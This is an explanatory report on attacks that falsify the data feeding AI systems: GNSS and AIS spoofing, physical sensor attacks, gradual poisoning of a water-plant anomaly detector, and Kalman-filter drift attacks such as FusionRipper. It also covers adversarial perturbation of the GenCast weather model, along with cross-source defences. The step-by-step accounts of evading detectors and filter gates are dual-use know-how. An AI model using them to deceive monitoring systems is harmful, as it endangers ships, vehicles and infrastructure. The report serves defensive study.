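# Falsified sensor feeds and cross-source checks in AI systems

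## What the feeds are and what it means to falsify them

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems act on data from outside sources. A program that schedules ships into a port, forecasts demand on a power grid or warns a pilot of other traffic may use satellite positions, ship and aircraft broadcasts, weather station measurements, camera images, radar tracks or written reports. Each of these data streams is a feed. Falsifying a feed means making it carry an untrue statement about the world in a form that the receiving system accepts. Access to a thermometer, a radio channel or a company that resells data can be enough to do this. The attacker does not have to break into the computer that runs the model or know how the model works, although such knowledge helps.

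### From an event to a decision

For example, a tanker anchored in the Gulf has a receiver that picks up signals from a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), such as GPS or Galileo, and computes the ship's latitude and longitude. The ship's transponder broadcasts that position and the ship's identity over the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and a shore station or satellite receives the message. A data provider collects messages from many such stations and sells them as one feed. The customer's software combines the AIS position with other data, such as a radar track or satellite image, into one picture, a step called fusion. From the fused picture, a model infers, for instance, that the tanker is waiting for a berth and will need a tug at six. A person or another program then sends the tug.

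The shore station receives the position the ship reports and does not measure it independently. A false position introduced at the ship's GNSS receiver therefore passes through every later stage in a well-formed message, while one introduced at the provider does not involve the ship at all. A map of false ship positions in the Gulf does not by itself show where along this path the false data entered. A temperature reading from a Paris airport follows the same kind of path, from the thermometer to a weather service to whoever acts on the figure.

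*SoK* (2025), a review of weaknesses in sensor hardware by Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, explains that a modern sensor contains a transducer, which turns a physical stimulus into a weak electrical signal, and circuits that amplify the signal, filter it and convert it into numbers. The designer intends those numbers to represent a particular stimulus, such as audible sound in the case of a microphone, but real components also respond to other stimuli. A microphone can register ultrasound, and some microphones turn light into what looks like a recorded voice. No one can tell from the numbers alone which stimulus produced them.

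### Situational awareness

A system or operator uses all this data for situational awareness, a picture of what is around it, what that means and what will happen next. The standard account, which the human-factors engineer Mica Endsley gave in 1995, has three levels. Level 1 is perception of the elements nearby, such as a vessel at a certain place with a certain speed. Level 2 is comprehension of what those elements mean for the task, for instance that the vessel is on a crossing course with a ferry. Level 3 is projection of what will happen next, for instance that the two will meet in twelve minutes. AI researchers also use the phrase for a model's knowledge of itself and its own circumstances, but this report does not use it in that sense.

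When level 1 is false, levels 2 and 3 can run without a mistake and still yield a false picture. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers on robots, vehicles and other AI systems that act physically, describes this as a cascade in which a misclassified object leads to flawed reasoning, then to unsafe plans and dangerous actions. It lists spoofing, jamming and data corruption among the attacks on perception, and loss of situational awareness among their results. The survey is organised around this cascade, but how much of an error survives each stage will differ between systems.

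### Noise, fault, jamming and spoofing

A reading can go wrong in four quite different ways, and a defence against one of them may do nothing against another.

| | What happens | What the system receives |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Random scatter affects every measurement | A value near the truth |
| Fault | A part breaks, sticks or drifts | A wrong value, or none |
| Jamming | Another signal drowns the genuine one | Nothing usable |
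| Spoofing | The sensor or receiver accepts a false signal as genuine | A plausible wrong value |

Noise largely averages out over many readings. Jamming can do great harm, but software can at least detect that readings are missing. A spoofed feed keeps arriving on time and in the proper format. Xiao and colleagues make the same distinction in computer security terms, classing jamming as an attack on a measurement's availability and spoofing as an attack on its integrity.

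Satellite navigation is vulnerable to false signals because civil GNSS signals use published formats, and a receiver that does not authenticate them has little basis for distinguishing a well-made false signal from a genuine one. In a common attack, the false signal starts in step with the genuine one so that the computed position does not jump. The false signal then drifts away and takes the computed position with it. People also use "GPS spoofing" for a different problem, in which a ship's crew deliberately broadcasts a false position over AIS. The crew knows the ship's true position, but others who receive the broadcast may accept the false one.

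Faults and attacks are the hardest to tell apart from the data alone, because a thermometer that drifts and one that somebody is warming can produce identical numbers. An attack is more likely, however, to affect the other sensors too. Engineers guard against faults by installing spares, since two sensors seldom break in the same way at the same moment. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai point out in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) that this reasoning fails against an attacker, because the spares sit in the same place, have the same protection and commonly come from the same supply chain, so whoever can reach one can reach them all. The attack is then a common cause, a single event that makes several sources wrong together. Sensor fusion has the same weakness, and Xiao and colleagues conclude that neither fusion, feedback control nor a more sophisticated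 perception model completely protects a system against manipulated hardware.

### Poisoning, in training and in operation

In machine learning, "poisoning" usually has a narrower meaning than falsifying a feed. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines poisoning attacks as interference with a model during training, for example by inserting malicious training data. Its nearest term for falsifying the feed of a model already in use is evasion, in which the attacker alters an input slightly to change the model's output.

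Falsified feeds fit the category of evasion only loosely. Evasion exploits a weakness in the model, which misreads an input that a person would often read correctly. When a ship's reported position is false, the model may process it without error, and a person would draw the same wrong conclusion from the same number. The taxonomy also uses the term "resource control" for an attacker's control over outside material that a model consumes while it runs, which is closer to the case of a falsified written report.

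In this report, sensor data poisoning means corrupting either the data a system takes in while it operates or the records it later learns from. One term covers both because many systems retrain on their own logs, so a false reading that goes unnoticed during operation can become a training example. These systems retrain because equipment ages and seasons change, and a model fitted to old readings starts to classify normal new ones as abnormal.

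Kravchik and colleagues showed how an attacker could gradually train a detector that guards an industrial plant to accept false readings. The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal sensor readings. At each moment, the software computes a residual for each sensor, the difference between its reading and the network's prediction. It raises an alarm if the largest residual stays above a set limit throughout a short window, so a brief spike does not trigger it. Suppose the attacker wants to report a low water level in a full tank so that the pumps keep filling it and it overflows. Reporting the false level all at once would trigger the alarm, so the attacker shifts the reported level in steps small enough to stay under the limit. The system logs each step as normal and retrains on it, which moves the network's predictions slightly towards the false value.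 After enough rounds, the attacker can report the full false level without raising an alarm.

They tried this on recorded data from a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore, simulating seven attacks that each falsify a tank's level reading. The simpler of their two methods got six of the seven past the detector, whether the network modelled sequences of 2 time steps or 30. This took between 1 and 39 injected stretches of readings. The seventh attack succeeded only at the shortest sequence length.

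These simulations from 2020 assume an attacker who knows everything about the detector, including when it retrains. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, tested an attacker who knows nothing about the model and can corrupt only the current portion of the data stream, using standard image corruptions. The model still lost performance on what it had learned before and adapted less well to new tasks. This only partly answers the objection that the simulated attacker knows too much, because the data were images and general damage is a less precise goal than getting one chosen attack past an alarm. Salish and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Continual Backdoor Training in IoT/CPS*, argue that such corruption also lasts, because a system that rehearses stored examples at every update also rehearses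 the corrupted ones, and small devices seldom keep the full history an investigator would need. Their argument is plausible, but their experiment, which used records of network traffic, did not test rehearsal.

Routine monitoring might not catch the attack. Vassilev and colleagues mention industrial detectors that retrain on operating data, and they classify the attack as availability poisoning, which degrades a whole model and which the usual performance measures tend to reveal. The water plant does not fit that description well, because Kravchik and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the retrained detector also raises no alarms on normal data. An operator who watched the false alarm rate would therefore notice nothing.

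### False alarms, missed detections and Bayes' rule

When Kravchik and colleagues halved the alarm limit, the attacker needed more injected samples and many of the attacks failed. They could have halved it again on that plant's data without trouble, but at some point a tight limit sets off alarms during normal operation. Every check on a feed has this tradeoff. Tightening the limit reduces missed detections (problems that raise no warning) but increases false alarms (warnings when nothing is wrong), and loosening it does the reverse.

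How much an alarm should change an operator's mind depends also on how common attacks are. Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic, and it is easiest in odds, where a probability of 1 in 1,000 becomes odds of 1 to 999:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a hypothesis is true before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are those afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Suppose, with invented figures, that a GNSS receiver suffers spoofing in one hour out of 1,000, and that its built-in check raises an alarm in 90 per cent of spoofed hours and 1 per cent of the others. The alarm sounds:

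- Likelihood ratio: 0.90 ÷ 0.01 = 90
- Posterior odds: 1 to 999, times 90, gives 90 to 999, a probability of about 8 per cent

Eleven out of twelve such alarms are false, even though the check raises no alarm in 99 per cent of hours without spoofing. The alarm is still strong evidence, since it raises the probability of spoofing about eightyfold. It is a good reason to check another instrument, but too weak on its own to justify turning the ship around.

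How strongly a reported position supports the conclusion that the ship is there depends on how much more likely the report is if the ship is there than if it is somewhere else. Equipment that works properly and hasn't been tampered with hardly ever reports the wrong position, so its reports carry great weight. If somebody can produce the report at will, it becomes more likely to arrive even when the ship is elsewhere. The ratio of the two probabilities then falls towards 1, and at 1 the report carries no weight. An engineer who estimates this ratio from years of ordinary logs accounts only for noise and faults.

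### Four defences

A quality score is a number or flag that shows how much to rely on a reading or a feed, so that a doubtful thermometer counts for less in the fused picture. Provenance is the record of where data came from, who handled it and what they did to it, and Vassilev and colleagues recommend such records for training sets as well. A consistency check tests whether reports from two or more sources could all be true at once, such as whether the radar shows a ship where AIS places one. A confidence threshold is the probability that a conclusion must reach before the system acts on it, and it should be higher where a wrong action would do more harm than a delay.

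## Listing the feeds and the points where each can be falsified

Protecting a system starts with listing its feeds. The easiest way to do this is to work backwards from each decision the system makes, writing down the data behind it and tracing those data back through each supplier to a sensor or a person who typed something. Starting from the contracts with data suppliers is quicker but misses feeds that nobody pays for. For example, many computers take the time of day from GNSS satellites, but few people think of the clock as a feed.

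The inventory has six entries for each feed: the quantity measured, the path it travels, who could alter it, whether anyone authenticates it, what it depends on upstream, and which decisions use it. For AIS, the quantity should be entered as "position as the ship reports it", because "ship position" hides the possibility that the report is false. Authenticating data means verifying who sent it and that nobody has changed it since. Data is often authenticated on some links of the path but not others, so a single yes or no for the whole feed can mislead.

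Here is the inventory for an imaginary port whose software schedules tugs from four feeds.

| | AIS | Port radar | Wind readings | Arrival notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Identity, position and speed, as each ship reports them | Distance and bearing of anything that reflects radio waves | Wind speed at one mast on the breakwater | Arrival time, as the ship's agent states it |
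| Path | Ship's GNSS receiver, transponder, shore station, data provider, port | Antenna, tracking software, port | Wind gauge, weather service, port | Agent's email, language model that extracts the time, port |
| Who could alter it | Crew; anyone transmitting nearby; anyone with access to the provider's systems | Anyone transmitting nearby; port staff; maintenance contractor | Anyone who can reach the mast; weather service staff | Agent; anyone who controls the agent's mailbox |
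| Authenticated? | Broadcast: no. Provider to port: yes | Echo: no. Antenna to port: yes | Gauge: no. Weather service to port: yes | Sender's domain: yes. Content: no |
| Depends on upstream | GNSS position; provider | Electricity; GNSS time | Weather service; mobile network | Ship's own estimate, or a ship-tracking website |
| Decisions | Which ships are waiting; when a tug leaves | Collision warnings | Whether the harbour closes | Who gets which berth |

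An auditor who looked only at the password-protected connection between the port and its AIS provider would mark that feed as authenticated, although the underlying broadcasts carry no authentication. The upstream row shows that an agent may copy the arrival time from a tracking website that uses the same AIS broadcasts, so the notice and the AIS feed would agree even when both were wrong. Readings from the least conspicuous feed, a single wind gauge on an open breakwater, can close the whole harbour.

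### Five entry points

Attackers can introduce false data at five kinds of place along these paths, and each calls for different access.

| Entry point | What the attacker changes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Physical stimulus at the sensor | The sensor's surroundings | Physical contact, or a position near enough to reach it with sound, light or radio waves |
| Forged signal | The signal that a receiver measures | A transmitter within range |
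| Unauthenticated message | A report in a format that receivers accept | A transmitter within range, or a connection to the network |
| Altered or replayed data | Data in transit or in a provider's hands | Control of a device, link or account that handles the data |
| Fake contributors | The apparent number of sources | Many ordinary phones or user accounts, or software that imitates them |

One attack may combine several of these, and a news report often leaves open which one the attacker used.

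### A physical stimulus at the sensor

Warming a thermometer changes its reading without any contact with the data, and the suspected tampering with a thermometer at a Paris airport is of this kind. Subtler attacks exploit the unintended responses of sensor hardware, which Xiao and colleagues divide into two groups. In the first, the sensor receives the kind of stimulus it was built to measure, but outside the range the designer planned for. For example, a very strong light can make an optical sensor give its maximum value whatever the scene. In the second, the sensor responds to a kind of stimulus it was not built to measure. Sound close to a motion sensor's natural vibration frequency can make it register movement, and electromagnetic interference through a charging cable can create false touches on a touchscreen.

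For the inventory, this means that someone could alter a reading without touching the sensor. Most of the studies Xiao and colleagues reviewed assume such an attacker. The attacker has usually practised on an identical device and judges success by watching an indicator light or the machine's behaviour.

Much of this evidence comes from laboratories. Zhang, Luo and colleagues reviewed 121 papers on attacks against cars, ground robots and drones in *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, and they stress that fooling one sensor is not the same as causing a crash. One attack they describe targets lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. False pulses can make a self-driving car detect a nonexistent vehicle ahead and brake. Researchers have shown this on certain hardware, but the attacker can create only a limited number of false points within a narrow angle, and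 newer lidars have countermeasures. Placing a false object within five metres of a modern sensor remains difficult. Zhang and colleagues think a moving false vehicle at medium range is more feasible, provided that the car gives the lidar data more weight than the camera's or the attacker deceives both sensors in coordination.

### A forged signal

The gradual GNSS attack described earlier is called carry-off. In June 2013, engineering students from the University of Texas at Austin carried it out from on board the yacht *White Rose of Drachs*. As the false signals slowly became dominant, the yacht's receiver followed them without a jump that might have raised suspicion. The bridge display then showed the yacht drifting off its line, and the crew took the ship off course by steering to correct a drift that did not exist.

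This was a demonstration, but forged satellite signals are now common in ordinary traffic. The US Department of Energy's Oak Ridge National Laboratory cites an independent website that tracks hundreds of spoofing incidents involving aircraft every day, along with thousands of jamming cases.

Thieves use false GPS positions to hide where a truck's load has gone. RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for alternatives to GPS, reproduces part of an Ars Technica article on an NBC News investigation in *Highway thieves are spoofing GPS to steal millions in data center-bound cargo* (2026). According to that investigation, thieves have taken more than $100 million of data centre equipment since June 2026. They break into the online accounts of freight brokers and trucking companies, bid for real shipments and send drivers, some of whom know nothing of the scheme, to collect the goods. IBTimes UK's *Organised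 Thieves Steal Over $100M in AI Data Centre Equipment* describes a load of server rack components worth about $10 million on its way from California to Texas. After a car struck the escort vehicle, the trailer drove on. A tracking app was following the load, but investigators found that somebody had apparently spoofed its coordinates.

Neither account explains how the thieves falsified the location. They may have transmitted false satellite signals to a tracker on the trailer. They may equally have fed false coordinates to the application through a phone or a stolen account, which would make the theft a case of altered data. The industry's language does not separate the two methods. RF Design's *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Targets Trucking* quotes a 2026 report by the National Motor Freight Traffic Association that calls GPS spoofing "a prevalent technique" in load thefts and describes it as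 manipulating the location data of trucks or trailers. The distinction matters to anyone buying protection, because a detector of radio signals, such as the portable one ORNL has built to recognise false GPS signals even when they are no stronger than the genuine ones, cannot reveal a false position typed into an account.

No one knows how often thieves do either. RF Design, citing the cargo theft analysts Verisk CargoNet, reports that North American cargo theft rose 60 per cent between 2024 and 2025, but that figure covers all kinds of theft. RNTF knows of no US statistics on the share that involves spoofing, and Austin Albright, who leads the ORNL team, is still planning research to find out how large the threat to trucking is.

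### An unauthenticated message

Forging an AIS report is easier than forging a GNSS signal, because a GNSS receiver takes a measurement, while an AIS report is only a ship's statement. Kessler and Zorri, in *AIS Spoofing*, list what the 1990s design left out. Receivers assume that the reported position is correct, and messages do not show when they were sent. The system also has no way to verify the sender or detect altered contents. Each transmitter has a nine-digit identity number, but anyone who can transmit AIS messages can use someone else's.

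In June 2021, an AIS track showed the British warship HMS *Defender* and the Dutch HNLMS *Evertsen* sailing from Odessa towards the Russian naval base at Sevastopol in Crimea. Photographs from the same hours showed both ships docked in Odessa. Kessler and Zorri consider whether the track was an information operation to pressure NATO or fabricated proof of NATO aggression for the Russian public, but they don't choose between the two explanations. On another occasion, six warships from Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands, including the aircraft carrier HMS *Queen Elizabeth*, appeared on AIS heading for the Irish Sea. Analysts found none of them in satellite images of the area.

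Warships suit false broadcasts because the rules exempt them from broadcasting and they generally keep silent, so no genuine message contradicts the false one. The chart on the bridge doesn't help a crew spot the fake either. Kessler and Zorri show a display of about a dozen vessels off the Florida coast in April 2024. Two are replays of tracks from 2021, and nothing on the screen distinguishes them from the rest.

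Of the five entry points, this one has some of the clearest evidence of regular use. Kessler and Zorri cite reports of false AIS tracks used to hide illegal fishing, smuggling and oil shipments that breach sanctions. Shore stations and satellites store the signals they receive, so false tracks also enter the historical record from which models may learn normal shipping patterns.

### Data altered or replayed on the way

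Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010, attacked the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It recorded readings from normal operation and played them back while it interfered with the machines, so operators in the control room saw nothing wrong. Every replayed value was a genuine measurement from the right sensor, and only its time was false, so it would have passed checks on format, range and plausibility. The attack needed deep access because the program had to run on the plant's own control equipment.

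On 23 April 2013, attackers needed only a login to publish a false report as the Associated Press. They took over its Twitter account and announced that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index lost about 1 per cent and recovered within minutes once the denial came. Many observers attributed the speed partly to trading programs that read headlines without waiting for a person. Verifying the account would not have exposed the false report, because the account did belong to the Associated Press.

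Generative AI has made a third kind of alteration easy. During the 2026 war between the United States, Israel and Iran, the Iranian newspaper *Tehran Times* published satellite images that it said showed a US radar in Qatar before and after an attack completely destroyed it. The Straits Times' *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* reports that researchers traced the picture to a 2025 Google Earth image of a US base in Bahrain that had been altered with AI. A row of cars was in identical positions in the original and the altered version. Another fake carried meaningless coordinates and an invisible watermark that Google's image generators add.

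A careful designer would not connect an automated system to a newspaper's social media posts, but professional suppliers are harder to rule out. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* describes how photographs that were very likely AI-generated passed from an agency, SalamPix, through the French agency Abaca Press into German picture databases. *Der Spiegel* removed several from its coverage, and the problem also affected *Die Zeit*, *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and others. An Iranian photographer admitted supplying images from a platform of the Revolutionary Guards without labelling them. The newsrooms used ordinary suppliers, and the false material entered two steps upstream, so an inventory that lists only direct suppliers would miss the point where it entered.

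AI-generated satellite imagery is also getting closer to real imagery. *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that Google introduced AI-generated satellite imagery in July 2026, then paused it after journalists, human rights advocates and analysts objected. *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) was one of the criticisms. In the wartime cases above, the fakes reached human readers and editors, which shows that false images enter professional supply chains but not yet that an automated system has acted on one.

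### Many fake contributors

Some feeds have no single sensor to attack. A traffic map infers congestion from the movements of many phones, so one odd phone makes little difference. In 2020 the Berlin artist Simon Weckert published a video in which he pulled a handcart holding 99 phones through almost empty streets, and Google Maps showed a traffic jam there. Every phone could report its true position and speed, with no messages altered, because the error arose when the map interpreted 99 slow phones as a street full of slow cars.

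The need to buy phones limits the scale of such an attack. In 2016 Gang Wang and colleagues removed this limit in a study of Waze, a navigation service that also relies on its users' reports. They wrote software that imitated phones and reported false congestion and accidents from simulated vehicles. Even one simulated device could make Waze redirect other drivers, and the researchers found ways to create them in large numbers. Waze could not reliably confirm a device's location.

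Both cases took place on live services, but an artist and a research team carried them out, so neither is evidence of criminal use. They show that one person can be the source of all the reports in a crowd-sourced feed, which undermines the common argument that such data can be trusted because many people would have to be wrong at once.

### What the attacker wants

Knowing who could alter a feed is more useful if you also consider what they would gain. In the imaginary port, a shipping agent wants an earlier berth, a smuggler wants a ship to go unnoticed and an extortionist wants the harbour closed. They would choose different feeds, and the agent would only need to send a misleading email.

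How hard it is to invent or hide an object depends on the feed. AIS shows only ships that report themselves, so a crew can hide its ship by switching the transponder off, and inventing a ship takes only the messages that describe it. Radar detects anything that reflects radio waves, so a large steel ship is hard to hide from it. Jamming can also hide an object, but it leaves a visible gap. RNTF cites a 2020 Mexican government estimate that GPS interference devices aided 85 per cent of the country's cargo thefts.

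If a feed reports an object in the wrong place, the system still shows the expected ship or lorry, so an operator has no missing track to investigate. Kessler and Zorri give the example of the oil tanker *Tulip*, which in December 2021 broadcast one route while satellite images showed it on another. A feed can also give the true position with a false identity, as when a vessel with a suspicious history takes the name of one with a clean record. A false position makes the port's software send the tug to the wrong place, and a false identity may lead it to let the wrong ship in.

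An attacker may also want only to keep the picture out of date, which can be done by replaying old readings. A digital signature alone does not prevent this, because an old message still has a valid signature. Kessler and Zorri note that a crude false track can serve its purpose even if analysts expose it days or weeks later, because the attacker may need only brief confusion in one area. Delays in genuine data also help such an attacker. In the same war, the satellite company Planet Labs extended the delay on its high-resolution images of the region from four days to two weeks, according to The Decoder, so anyone who relied on them to refute a fake had to wait longer.

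The last aim is to make people distrust good data. In a 2020 opinion article for the Australian defence website The Forge, Jacob Simpson makes this the central goal of a strategy against an enemy's AI-built picture of the battlefield. He argues that a single successful deception might permanently damage a commander's trust in the system. The commander would then second-guess its output, decide more slowly and underuse it. Simpson reasons from how such systems work and gives no example of this happening. "Permanently" also seems too strong, since people do regain trust in instruments after a repair.

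The fake radar image from the *Tehran Times* shows how the effect could arise. Hindustan Times' *AI-modified satellite images spark new wave of misinformation online amid US-Iran war*, drawing on a Financial Times analysis, reports that genuine Planet Labs images showed damage to the American radar system. Anyone who concluded that the radar was intact because the published picture was false would have been wrong. Software can make a similar error if it detects one false reading and stops using an otherwise sound feed. The inventory should therefore also record what the system would lose without each feed. If the tug scheduler dropped AIS, its radar tracks would have no names, and the port would know that a ship was waiting but not which one.

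## Tracing how a false reading becomes a wrong conclusion

The inventory shows where false data can enter, but many false readings change no decision. In the imaginary port, if the wind is blowing at 8 knots, a gauge reading of 9 does no harm, but a reading of 45 closes the harbour. So the next step is to trace each feed through the software and find out whether each stage shrinks an error, passes it on or enlarges it.

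Zhang and colleagues trace these errors in vehicles by drawing a graph of each attack. Each node is an error in one component, with notes on how precisely the attacker controls it and whether it lasts from one scan to the next. Each link is labelled with the condition under which one error causes another. For the lidar attack described earlier, the graph shows how a false vehicle at medium range can make the car brake hard. A tracker, which joins detections from successive scans into one moving object, can fill the gaps between intermittent false detections. A prediction module then extends the track forward in time and may predict a collision. The graphs show which conditions would block an attack, but do not include probabilities.

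Such a graph needs particular care where a filter weights readings, a learned model amplifies small changes, or a language model treats text in its input as an instruction.

### How a filter weights and rejects readings

Many navigation systems use a Kalman filter, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of a quantity and corrects it whenever a reading arrives. For a single quantity, such as how far east a ship lies, the correction is:

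new estimate = old estimate + gain × residual

The residual is the reading minus the old estimate. The gain is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the estimate moves towards the reading:

gain = P ÷ (P + R)

P is the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the estimate, and R is the variance of the reading. The gain is near 1 when the estimate is much less certain than the reading, and near 0 when it is much more certain. Each correction reduces P, but P grows again between readings because the ship may have moved.

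A gate discards readings that are too far from the prediction. A common version divides the squared residual by P + R and discards the reading if the result exceeds 3.84, which should happen to only about one in twenty genuine readings.

An attacker can shift the estimate using false readings that each pass the gate. Suppose the tanker at anchor has a filter with a gain of 0.2 and a gate of 15 m. The formulas above then give a standard deviation of about 3.4 m for the estimate and 6.8 m for each GNSS reading. The filter would discard a single false reading 140 m away. But if the attacker places every false reading 14 m beyond the current estimate, each one passes the gate and moves the estimate by 0.2 × 14 = 2.8 m.

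| Step | Estimate before | False reading | Residual | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m | 14 m | 14 m | 2.8 m |
| 2 | 2.8 m | 16.8 m | 14 m | 5.6 m |
| 6 | 14 m | 28 m | 14 m | 16.8 m |
| 50 | 137.2 m | 151.2 m | 14 m | 140 m |

After 50 steps the estimate is 140 m from the ship, and the gate has not rejected any readings. From step 6 onwards, the estimate is more than 15 m from the ship's true position, so the gate would reject a genuine reading if one arrived.

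The attacker has to know roughly where the estimate is and keep moving the false readings ahead of it. If the false readings stayed 14 m from the ship, the residual would shrink and the estimate would settle 14 m off. Each residual looks acceptable on its own, but all fifty point the same way, and a cumulative test, which adds up residuals over time, can detect that.

A genuine second source limits the error that false readings can cause. Suppose a shore radar measures the same position, with the same gain and gate, and its readings alternate with the false ones. Each radar reading removes a fifth of the accumulated error, and the error never exceeds 14 m. With five radar readings for every false one, it stays below about 4.2 m. Engineers have often expected fusion to withstand GNSS spoofing for this reason, but the argument holds only while the genuine source keeps its weight in the position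 estimate.

### FusionRipper

*Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) tested that expectation on the software that Baidu's Apollo driving system uses to locate a car on its map. The software fuses GPS positions, which it takes in once a second, with lidar positions, which it gets five times a second by matching laser scans to a stored map. It uses motion sensors to track the car's movement between these updates.

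They first searched for the most damaging sequence of ten false GPS readings. On synthetic data without noise, the position error never exceeded 7.6 cm. On a recorded drive, the error in 76 per cent of the ten-second windows stayed below the roughly 90 cm needed to take a car off a local road, because the lidar kept correcting the position estimate.

In 14 per cent of the windows, however, the error passed 2 m and grew exponentially. Statistical tests linked these windows to periods when the lidar matching or the filter's own estimate was unusually uncertain. This link follows from the gain formula, in which a larger P raises the gain on the false GPS reading and a larger R for the lidar weakens the lidar's correction. The false readings then pulled the estimate so far off that the gate rejected the lidar as an outlier, the same reversal as at step 6 of the tanker example. Shen and colleagues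 call this the take-over effect.

An attacker cannot see the filter's uncertainty but can infer it from how the car moves. In the FusionRipper attack, a following vehicle shifts the target's GPS position sideways by a small constant amount. When the car strays about 30 cm, enough to touch the lane line on a local road, the attacker takes this as a sign that the filter is in a weak period and rapidly enlarges the shift. Like the crew of the *White Rose of Drachs*, the car steers to correct an error that does not exist, and it leaves its lane.

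The researchers ran the attack on six recorded drives, starting from every possible moment and allowing two minutes each time. With the best settings for each drive, it took the car off the road in at least 97 per cent of attempts and onto the wrong side in at least 91.3 per cent. A real attacker would do less well, because they would not know the best settings in advance. With settings chosen from trials on other drives, the attack took the car off the road in 84.2 per cent of attempts on average and onto the wrong side in 80.7 per cent. Success also depended on waiting for a weak period before enlarging the shift. On one drive, enlarging it without waiting took the car off the road in only about 10 per cent of attempts.

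The car's obstacle detection could not prevent this. In Apollo, as in most such designs at the time, the perception software looked for obstacles, and only the localisation software determined whether the car was on the road.

The study's evidence comes from recordings and from simulations in which the car hit a barrier and a stop sign. Apollo's was the only production-grade software of this kind the researchers could obtain, so the results do not show whether other companies' cars had the same weakness. The results are also limited to software from 2020.

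Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, later looked for evidence that the attack does not alter. They used a camera to measure the car's position between the lane markings and compared it with the fused position. On recorded drives, this check detected every attack without a false alarm. A full-size test vehicle drove out of its lane without the check but stopped inside the lane with it. The check needs lane markings, which junctions often lack, but only 15 of 1,813 attack runs reached their goal on a stretch without them.

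The perfect score depends on the camera and the GPS receiver being independent sources, because the researchers tested an attack on the lane detection alone but not one that deceived both together. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) report in *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving* that a similar check with a camera and a detailed map also detected GPS attacks in time, in a simulator and on a public dataset. Researchers have also used FusionRipper to test other defences, including the roadside detector in *Infrastructure-enabled GPS Spoofing Detection and Correction* (2022).

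### Small changes that a learned model amplifies

In the one-dimensional filter above, the gain never exceeds 1, so a false reading cannot move the estimate past the reading itself. A learned model has no such limit, and *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) shows how much this matters in GenCast, Google's forecasting model.

Weather centres combine observations from satellites, balloons, aircraft, ships and ground stations with a recent short-range forecast. This is called data assimilation, and it produces a grid of values that covers the globe. GenCast takes the two latest grids and produces one for 12 hours later. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps until a plausible state of the atmosphere remains. It then uses its own output as input to forecast the next 12 hours, and so on.

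The attack adds small changes to the two starting grids. The researchers calculated how strongly the forecast at a chosen place responds to each input value, adjusted all the values slightly in the most damaging direction and repeated this 50 times. For each weather variable, they kept the average change at zero and capped the spread of the changes, so that the changes resembled ordinary measurement noise.

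A simplified case shows why a model that copes well with random noise may still be vulnerable to such tiny changes if somebody chooses them. Suppose a forecast were a weighted sum of n input values. Random errors would mostly cancel out, but errors of the same typical size that somebody had matched to the weights would all push the forecast the same way, and their combined effect would be √n times as large. One GenCast grid holds more than five million values, and the square root of five million is about 2,200. GenCast is not a weighted sum, so this figure does not estimate its sensitivity.

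The researchers drew 100 sites at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres and picked a random date in 2022 for each. At every site they tried to produce false forecasts of extreme wind, temperature and rain two days ahead. They counted a forecast as extreme if it passed a threshold based on the top 1 per cent of past deviations from normal.

| | Average added noise needed for a false extreme | Average change with 0.25% added noise | Chance of detecting the smallest successful attack |
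|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | About 0.08% | 30.7 m/s | 3.07% |
| Temperature | About 0.08% | 24.6 °C | 2.96% |
| Rain in 12 hours | Under 0.05% | 221 mm | 0.20% |

A wind of 30.7 m/s averaged over 12 hours is comparable to the peak winds of a weak hurricane. Imgrund and colleagues put the alteration at less than 0.1 per cent of the measurements, which is less than a single polar-orbiting satellite supplies. The percentages in the experiments instead measure the size of the added noise relative to the normal error in the grid. The changes are spread across the whole globe. The researchers consider this realistic for one satellite, because it passes over the entire surface about every 12 hours and nearly a hundred satellites from different countries supply data.

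The same method can hide real extreme weather. The researchers altered the data from two and a half days before the peak of three past disasters. The forecast for Cyclone Amphan, which struck India and Bangladesh in 2020, then showed the storm raining itself out at sea, and looked plausible at every step. The forecast track of Hurricane Katrina in 2005 no longer reached New Orleans. The European heat wave of 2006 also disappeared from the forecast, but a forecaster might well have questioned the predicted temperatures of 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea in the middle of a heat wave.

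To see whether a defender could detect the changes, they used a statistical test for excess noise, assuming that the defender knew the normal amount exactly. The test caught fewer than 3.1 per cent of the attacks but most of those made with two older methods. These rates apply to the smallest changes that produce a false extreme, not to the larger ones behind the hurricane-force winds. The test measures only the amount of noise, so one that looks for suspicious patterns in the noise might still detect the attacks.

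The experiment assumes that the attacker knows the model completely, which may not hold in an attack on a weather service. The assumption is reasonable for GenCast and other models whose developers have published them. Without that knowledge, the attacker would have to learn by trial and error. If the service issued a forecast every 12 hours, 1,000 trials would take about 500 days.

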